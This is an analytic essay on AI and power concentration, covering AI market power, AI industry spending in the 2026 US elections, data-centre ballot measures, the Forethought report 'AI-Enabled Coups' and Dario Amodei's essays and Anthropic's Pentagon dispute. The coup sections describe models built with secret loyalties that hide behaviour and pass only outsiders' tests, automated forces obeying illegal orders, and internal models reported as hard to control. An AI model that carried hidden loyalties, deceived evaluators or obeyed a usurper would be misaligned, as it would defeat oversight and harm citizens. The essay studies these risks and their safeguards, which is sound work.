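Kurz's patent reforms would do fairly little about AI models, because developers protect their best ones mainly through secrecy and the cost of computing power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose targeting training data instead. They want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over payment and use. Because anyone can copy information cheaply, its price tends towards zero, and whoever can collect and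 process the most of it captures much of the value. Collective bargaining could give producers some leverage over future data, but a company can often find a substitute for what one group withholds.

### Who profits from AI

The political economist Nick Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (January 2026) also deals with who captures AI's value. The publisher's description, in Leigh Bureau's *Silicon Empires*, presents powerful companies and states as rivals for control, with corporate ambitions in tension with national interests. Kurz mostly treats the state as something that wealthy people influence and that voters could reclaim. Srnicek's approach suggests that even if nobody lobbied a government, it might be reluctant to restrain its largest companies because it may need them against other countries.

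So far, the evidence of market power in AI is much stronger for chips and computing than for models:

| | Signs of market power | Signs of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026 | Google designs its own chips and holds more AI computing power than anyone else |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2026 | Amazon lost three percentage points in a year |
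| Language models | Few companies can afford to train a leading model | Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 |

Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% means it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make, before expenses such as research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of that quarter's revenue as net income. This looks very much like the monopoly profit Kurz describes, although part of it is a return on decades of research. Google's own chips, which Epoch AI credits for Google's lead in computing power, show that a rich enough customer can find an alternative to Nvidia.

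The cloud market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that new companies have entered the top ten, including SpaceX with 3% of the market and Anthropic with 2%. But Google gained almost as much market share as Amazon and Microsoft lost, so the three companies' combined share fell by only about one point. Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and technology companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

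Competition between model developers is much fiercer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, compared with 9 in January 2024. It also finds that the models offering the best quality for their price typically hold that position for only a few months. Falling prices don't always reduce users' bills, though, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

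The leading developers' accounts don't look like those of established monopolies. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

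Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of what customers pay for AI models therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

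Kurz could reply that companies in a technology race lose money until somebody wins. That is possible, and Anthropic's promise to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, makes sense only if it expects far larger revenues. But if both losses and profits count as evidence for the theory, neither can test it. A better test is whether prices rise and the leading model is overtaken less often once weaker developers have dropped out.

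Cheap models wouldn't necessarily prevent a monopoly in computing power. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that whoever controls access to computing power can decide whose models compete and whose start-ups grow. Kurz's argument about market power may therefore apply to the companies that supply computing power, even if it doesn't apply to the developers who buy it.

### Money in the 2026 elections

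AI companies used to spend fairly little on politics. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. In the 2026 congressional elections, AI companies and investors spent far more through super PACs and related groups. These are the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| Group | Wants | Spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
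|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, on the other side, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation of AI.

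Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future's Republican committee and an allied group spent that sum on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

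The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, so the industry's opponents of regulation got the result they wanted despite being outspent.

Some of the people involved gave much larger sums outside these groups. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections. About half went to Texas Republicans, who lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. They put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly for Republicans. A strong national swing to the Democrats explains many of these losses, so they don't show that the money had no effect, only that it couldn't overcome a swing of that size.

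Money probably matters more in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less familiar. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future claimed several early victories, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that all four of the Texas candidates it backed won or reached a runoff.

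Voters may not know that they are choosing between positions on AI. Gold notes that an ad for one of those Texans, Chris Gober, praised him as a conservative and mentioned American technology and the race with China, but not AI. Unpopular industries have good reason to campaign this way. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Campaign spending can also influence politicians in ways that a count of winners doesn't measure. A politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores might leave AI regulation alone for fear of facing the same. A new member of Congress with no strong views on AI may listen more closely to a group that helped with the campaign. Whether Congress overrides state AI laws, as Leading the Future wants, will be a better measure of its donors' influence.

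Rich donors funded both sides, which complicates Kurz's argument. Public First's money partly offset Leading the Future's and paid for advocacy that supporters of regulation might not have been able to afford themselves. But one company supplied half of Public First's funds, and large developers can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. If voters can hear only the positions that some AI company or investor is willing to pay for, money still strongly influences the debate.

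### The votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, people in 10 states voted directly on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and nearly all the votes went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

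These votes are good evidence that some of the world's richest companies can lose when the question is simple and the burdens are local. The issue also helped candidates. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate race in Ohio, campaigned on unease about data centres.

However, places where people were already angry were probably the most likely to hold a vote, so the results don't measure opinion across the country. They also don't show how much difference money makes, which would require comparing what each side spent in each town. And people who voted to protect their water supply weren't necessarily voting against monopoly or concentrated power.

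If one town refuses a data centre, the company can often build it in another, and local votes cannot change patent law, taxes or merger rules. If enough towns refuse, computing power could become scarcer and existing data centres more valuable. This would mainly benefit the large companies that already own most of the computing power.

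## Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar: seizing power with AI in place of people

In Kurz's account, rich people gain political power by influencing elections and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider whether a small group could instead take over a state by using AI for work that used to need many human supporters. They conclude that a few people, or even one person, might manage it, and that established democracies would not be immune.

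Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and would eventually control robots that can replace soldiers. No army has robots like that yet. They don't claim to know how many people would want to seize a country, but they think the most plausible usurper is someone who starts out wanting much less power.

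### How coups succeed

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup depends more on what everyone expects everyone else to do than on how many soldiers the plotters have. Davidson explains this argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan. Officers rarely want to fight their colleagues, and they want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, traditionally by seizing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to come true as more officers believe it and side with the plotters.

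An officer's expectation of whether a coup will succeed can outweigh his preference between the sides. In an invented example, an officer loses 20 points if he ends up on the losing side, gains 4 for backing the side he prefers, and thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. If he prefers the government, joining the coup gives him −20(1 − p) on average and staying loyal gives him 4 − 20p, so he joins when p is above 60%. An officer who prefers the plotters joins when p is above 40%. Both therefore stay loyal when p is below 40% and join when it is above 60%.

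Small forces can therefore win. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They also count Gabon, where 150 soldiers won over their own army and overthrew President Léon M'ba. France did not accept the coup, and its troops put him back in office within days.

Winning over the army isn't enough either, because somebody has to run the country afterwards. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power. He thinks sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

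AI soldiers wouldn't worry about ending up on the losing side, so plotters wouldn't have to win them over as they would human soldiers. But the plotters would have to know how the machines would respond to an order nobody had given them before. Plotters who could test this reliably in advance would take a much smaller risk than a general who has to sound out his colleagues.

### Soldiers who refused

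The argument assumes that people's reluctance to obey has really stopped others from seizing power. Two well-documented cases support this.

On August 18, 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded most of the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup, and large crowds came to protect the building. Some tank crews switched to Yeltsin's side, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming the parliament. The defence minister pulled his troops out on August 21, after three protesters had died.

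In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, and the military banned all political activity, including parliament's. Special forces broke into the National Assembly through its windows. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denies. Kwak didn't remove them. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had told reinforcements on their way to the building to wait before crossing a bridge. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 lawmakers who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

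Conscience was only part of the reason these attempts failed. Several Soviet commanders seem to have been waiting to see who would win, as Singh's theory predicts. One person's refusal may also achieve nothing. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and found another commander, and in June the army killed at least several hundred people.

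Machines that obeyed Yoon at once might have cleared the Assembly before enough lawmakers arrived to vote. But if they had been designed to put the constitution first, they might have refused sooner than the soldiers did. Deciding whether to refuse would have been difficult, because South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in an emergency. So replacing soldiers with machines doesn't have to remove the check on power, but someone has to decide beforehand which orders the machines will refuse.

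### Generals, presidents and companies

People can seize power in several ways, and AI would help with each of them differently:

| Route | Who leads it | The usual obstacle | What advanced AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Officers | Other soldiers may stay loyal to the government | Automated forces could follow orders that soldiers would refuse |
| Executive coup | A head of state who removes the checks on the office | Courts, legislators and officials resist | AI could plan the legal and political moves and replace unwilling officials |
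| Private force | The head of an AI company, or an official with a secret programme | Building an army takes many people and years, and others notice | AI and robots could design and make weapons with few human witnesses |

Officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Elected leaders are the more familiar danger there. In the AXRP interview, Davidson's main example is Venezuela, though he also mentions Hungary. An executive coup can take years, and there may be no single day when soldiers have to choose a side. Yoon's attempt was unusual because an elected president used troops to try to seize power in one night.

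Davidson and colleagues add that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. A president with cheap AI labour could investigate or sue far more opponents without any new law. This is the danger of perfect enforcement that Bullock and colleagues describe, except that here the leader chooses whom to enforce the law against.

Companies have rarely staged coups, though Davidson mentions an American fruit company that helped arrange one in a poor country. The East India Company is a closer precedent because it had its own army, but its soldiers were people, and many eventually rebelled. Modern arms manufacturers compete with one another and don't supply the soldiers who use their weapons. Davidson worries that a dominant AI company might design all the machines that do the fighting.

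He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". His rough reasoning is that a coup would take a couple of steps, each with a probability of perhaps 40%, which would give 16%, and he is unsure whether to add the company and government routes together. We can infer from the figure that he takes the danger seriously, but not much more. He thinks an executive coup is more likely in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already done much of what a coup requires.

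### Machines that obey one leader

The first of three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution, such as a president, general or chief executive. The leader could exploit this only if AI could do the work of officials or soldiers, the institution used it widely, and the systems put the leader's orders above the law.

The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurries to buy military robots during a crisis. The president is commander-in-chief, so it seems natural that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the president and the law but don't specify which takes priority, and in some situations the robots obey an illegal order.

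Today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave human operators to check that orders are legal. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would clearly violate the purpose of the US constitution, but he isn't confident that the text would forbid it. He also thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the machines joined it and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

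The main safeguard is to settle the rules before AI replaces people. Davidson and colleagues want AI in government to follow the law and not serve any party's interests. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they don't want any one person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed his own rules for AI weapons.

Rules still need interpreting, and the report's appendix considers three ways an AI system could interpret them. It could follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, but that would give them too much power. It could defer to a committee, but then the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have that kind of power today, because the army would probably ignore judges who claimed the right to run the country. Or the system could use its own judgement, but it might then accept a loophole that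 any soldier would find ridiculous. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing systems on a huge number of difficult cases and choosing the principles that fail least often. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who makes the final decision about what the rules mean.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines might follow the law too faithfully. The United States, for example, exists because American colonists broke British law. Davidson agreed that an automated army would have a built-in answer to questions such as whether to stop California from seceding, and that people should think very carefully before choosing that answer.

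### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has built it to secretly serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for the institution that uses it. Davidson and colleagues think executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to do this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try.

Building a secret loyalty into an AI model would be hard today, because many people work on each important model and current systems are too unreliable to keep up a sophisticated deception. But researchers have shown that developers can train a model to hide a behaviour until particular circumstances arise, and that tests don't always find it.

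Davidson and colleagues expect it to become easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems once AI does most AI research. A chief executive might then need no human accomplices, and few people would be watching. Those systems could help build the same loyalties into their successors. Eventually a compromised model might help design military systems, and inspecting them when the army bought them would be too late.

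Part of this has begun. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. But people can still check code that AI writes, and at Google DeepMind they still steer or contribute to most code changes.

Davidson gave AXRP several reasons why a company's leader might fail or not dare to try. Someone could keep an old copy of the model and discover its hidden loyalty years later with better tests. An army would also use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and even a very capable model might not be able to make them all ultimately answer to one person. A president who openly demands loyal AI systems doesn't have these problems.

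Filan suggested another deterrent, which is that an executive who had taught an AI system to deceive everyone else might reasonably wonder whether it was deceiving him too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders and could train the system to pass only the outsiders' tests. But he accepted that executives worried about losing control of their AI would hesitate to spread it through the army.

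The safeguard here is independent inspection of the finished model, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies would also need security that stops their own executives from secretly changing a model. Davidson later suggested that developers deposit copies of their models with a trusted outside body, which could retest them as testing methods improved. Two independent developers could also have their AI systems check each other, or one company's system could control a military robot while another's could shut the robot down.

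### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is that a few people might have much stronger AI than everyone else. This could happen if one developer got far ahead, or if a few people inside a developer kept the best models for themselves. Executives would have access to the best models by default. A head of state might demand access on grounds of national security, or gain it by putting all development into one government project.

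Even one company could have an enormous AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched people while using as much computation as a brain, the company could run:

10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million copies, or 10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion copies

The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. But even a million copies working day and night would put in as many hours as nearly five million people, more than three times Amazon's workforce.

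Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and they think AI that does AI research could turn a short lead into a huge one. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI had fully automated this research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a company four months ahead would have roughly the advantage that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page.

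In one scenario, a government puts a single official in charge of all frontier AI. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then uses them to make later systems secretly loyal to him. No other organisation has AI capable of detecting this. All three risk factors are present, and his exclusive access to advanced AI made the other two much easier to create.

To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to give their strongest capabilities to several independent groups, including employees, auditors and legislators from different parties. If a capability is too dangerous to share, these groups should at least be able to see how the company uses it.

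### What companies keep to themselves

The gap between internal and public models has become an open issue in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was heavily using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. The company described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, two of its earlier models.

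By November the gap between internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

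Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but it also gives the company the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

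Two details in the report are reassuring about the risk of a coup, though not about much else. The sources say the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which should deter anyone from relying on them to stage a coup. More than two dozen people were also willing to talk to a journalist. Knowledge of what these models can do isn't yet limited to a few executives, and employees who object can still warn the public.

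Companies have also tried sharing their models selectively. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In September, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Selective sharing gives defenders a head start and gives more people access to the models, but the company still decides who counts as trusted.

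A government that decides case by case who gets frontier models might give the best AI to its political allies and deny it to their opponents. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives ask for clear rules instead, though mostly out of concern for business.

### Would rivals or slow robots prevent it?

One objection is that competitors would catch up. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading public ones, and a group that seized power would face opponents with AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. By their figures, each year the cost of training a leading model was rising 2.5-fold while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three, so others could often catch up within a year or two. They also say a coup is much less likely when there are several similar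 companies.

They reply that a delay of months could become decisive if AI research accelerated. Opponents also need to catch up with the models that companies use internally, and outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are. An equally good model wouldn't help much against a president whose AI already runs the army and the ministries, so competition is a better defence against a company than against a government.

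Another reasonable objection is that robots are slow to build. Factories take years, armies buy equipment slowly, and no company could hide the construction of an army today. Davidson and colleagues respond that a coup may need only a small part of a country's forces, and that an attacker might take control of existing military machines. They cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. But even if robots become that cheap to run, it could take a long time to build millions of them, and they might not work well in combat.

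Slow progress in robotics matters most for a company that wants its own army, and makes it look unlikely that a company will build one for some time. It matters much less for an elected leader dismantling a democracy, who mostly needs people to process files, draft orders, watch opponents and argue in court. AI can learn to do this work without a body. The police and the army could still refuse orders at the end, as they partly did in Seoul, but the leader might have removed most of the other checks by then.

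### Who guards against the guards?

Measures to prevent a coup can also help someone take power. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. Some may have been involved in the coup attempt, but the purge removed many people who might have resisted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the following year he won a referendum that greatly expanded his powers. A government could similarly take over an AI company to stop its executives from staging a coup, and then put its own supporters in charge.

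On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Davidson whether an employee might secretly train a company's AI to refuse to help with coups. Davidson was nervous about the idea because it is so similar to creating a secret loyalty. He said such covert changes should be taboo whatever the motive, and that employees should decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle.

As a general safeguard, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing oversight among the executive, the legislature, members of several parties, and people outside government. Davidson and colleagues also argue that powerful people should want these rules now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to break them. This argument is persuasive for politicians who expect to lose an election one day, but less so for those who already control the courts.

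Here are their main recommendations:

| AI developers should | Governments should |
|---|---|
| Train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Write these requirements into contracts and legislation |
| Let independent groups test whether the models really behave this way | Build enough expertise in the executive and the legislature to oversee developers |
| Disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power | Set rules for the government's own use of AI |
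| Require several people to approve sensitive AI research, and keep records of it | Avoid combining all frontier development in one project unless other risks make it necessary |

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, because so little now restrains companies or the government. He would still prefer several regulated developers that can check one another.

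A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but they think some would survive because no one person could cancel them, such as limits that a developer builds into the AI it supplies to the government. This reply has a weakness, because the government can switch developers. In late February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use.

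Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army through secret loyalties. It also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses a request. Contract limits would therefore work best if the law imposed the same ones on every supplier.

Disclosure rules have become slightly stricter since *AI-Enabled Coups* came out. At the time, American developers didn't have to tell the public what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a company could comply without considering whether its models could help someone seize power.

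## Amodei: an AI company's chief on the danger from governments and companies

Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company might be able to seize control of a state. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company he and six others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. In two long essays from 2026, he accepts that companies like his own are dangerous, but he fears governments more, and China's most of all.

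In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They represent what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI system, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought then that such AI might be only a year or two away, though it could take considerably longer. He worries that terrorists could misuse a small part of this "country", but worries more about a government or company controlling all of it.

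### Four tools for taking power

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Amodei starts from the premise that rulers need people who may refuse to obey. He lists four uses of AI that could remove this limit on rulers' power.

Millions or even billions of autonomous armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. AI surveillance could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A ruler could spread propaganda through AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. AI could also advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy. Amodei calls such an adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany.

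The evidence is best for surveillance, since Chinese police already use facial recognition against unrest. The war in Ukraine shows what drones can do, though people still controlled most of them when Amodei wrote. His claim that AI could brainwash most people goes well beyond what experiments on persuasion have found. A list of secret dissidents might be full of mistakes, but a government that punished the people on it could still frighten everyone else into silence.

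Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest by drones, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. He thinks other defences, such as friendly drones and better computer security, would work only for a country with comparable AI. Like Davidson and colleagues, he also fears that AI research done by AI could turn a lead into a runaway advantage.

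Even a balance of power wouldn't protect everyone. Several blocs with equally good AI might deter one another while each repressed its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Ranking the actors

Amodei ranks four kinds of actor by how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression:

| Actor, most worrying first | Why he fears it | What limits the danger |
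|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Difficulty making advanced chips in quantity |
| Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the usual safeguards | Laws and norms against turning the army and spies on citizens, though these are eroding in some countries |
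| Non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run frontier models on them | They can't develop the next models, and most are less repressive than China |
| AI companies | They train the models, know best how to use them, and some reach hundreds of millions of people | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

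Amodei puts AI companies last among the dangers, although they would come first if access to AI were all that mattered. This ranking is convenient for the head of an AI company, but he has a good reason for it, since Anthropic has no police, prisons or army. However, a company might not need its own if it supplied the AI that ran a government's army and ministries. A secret loyalty in that AI, of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, could give the company's executives control of both. Amodei does say that companies' connections to government need watching.

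His focus on China is more controversial. Amodei says that refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools and data centres may be the single most important step democracies can take. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued for years that such controls push China to develop its own chips and deprive American companies of a huge market. Amodei compares selling the chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He expects China to remain several years behind in chip production and thinks powerful AI will probably arrive in that time.

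Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, and Amodei has one in holding back Chinese competitors. The record partly supports both of them. The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from making good models, but they can still limit how many copies of those models China can run.

The physicist Max Tegmark made a more basic objection in 2024, when Amodei first proposed that democracies should race ahead together. Tegmark called this a suicide race because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the winner would be the AI. Amodei replies that export controls would give democracies a lead of a few years, and that they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. This plan is reasonable if the lead is that long, but a lead of only months would leave little time for extra care.

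A reader could also accept everything Amodei says about China and still rank the dangers differently. China's citizens already can't vote their government out, so AI would mainly make an existing dictatorship harder to remove. Citizens of a democracy could lose a freedom they have now, and they have far more influence over their own government than over China's. Amodei would answer that a democracy weaker than China in AI might lose its freedom anyway.

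### Arming democracies, with limits

Amodei thinks AI-equipped autocracies can be resisted only by matching and outclassing them, so he wants democracies to have AI tools too. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which sometimes attacks the body. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

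Amodei wants an outright ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses, so he asks only for great caution and safeguards. His main fear is that a handful of people with their "fingers on the button" could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also wants an international taboo, and suggests treating some uses of AI as crimes against humanity.

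The ban on domestic surveillance might survive the competition Amodei describes, because spying on Americans does little to help the United States defeat a Chinese fleet. The limits on weapons look much weaker. If an enemy's drones react in milliseconds, a democracy that makes its own wait for a person's approval may lose, and its generals will know this. The pressure is worse if, as Amodei argues, the leader in AI could gain a runaway advantage, because each side then has a reason to hurry and to treat safeguards as delay.

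Software that reads foreign messages can also read domestic ones, and a drone built to defend Taiwan can also be used over Chicago. A government may therefore acquire everything it needs for repression without breaking the limits, and only the law and the people running the system would then restrain it. Amodei acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve it.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

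A month after Amodei published the essay, the US government tested two of his limits. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

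In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. In his post, Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Built In. On March 3, he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. The formal order was narrower than his post and covered contractors' work for the department.

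The department argued that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military conducts its operations. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. The department has a serious point about democracy, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is out of date. Amodei had pointed out in his January essay that the US constitution would probably allow the government to record conversations on every street corner, although until recently nobody could have listened to them all.

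The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |

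In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). The judges in Washington instead treated the case as a contract dispute and noted that the department had tolerated the company's public warnings for years. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

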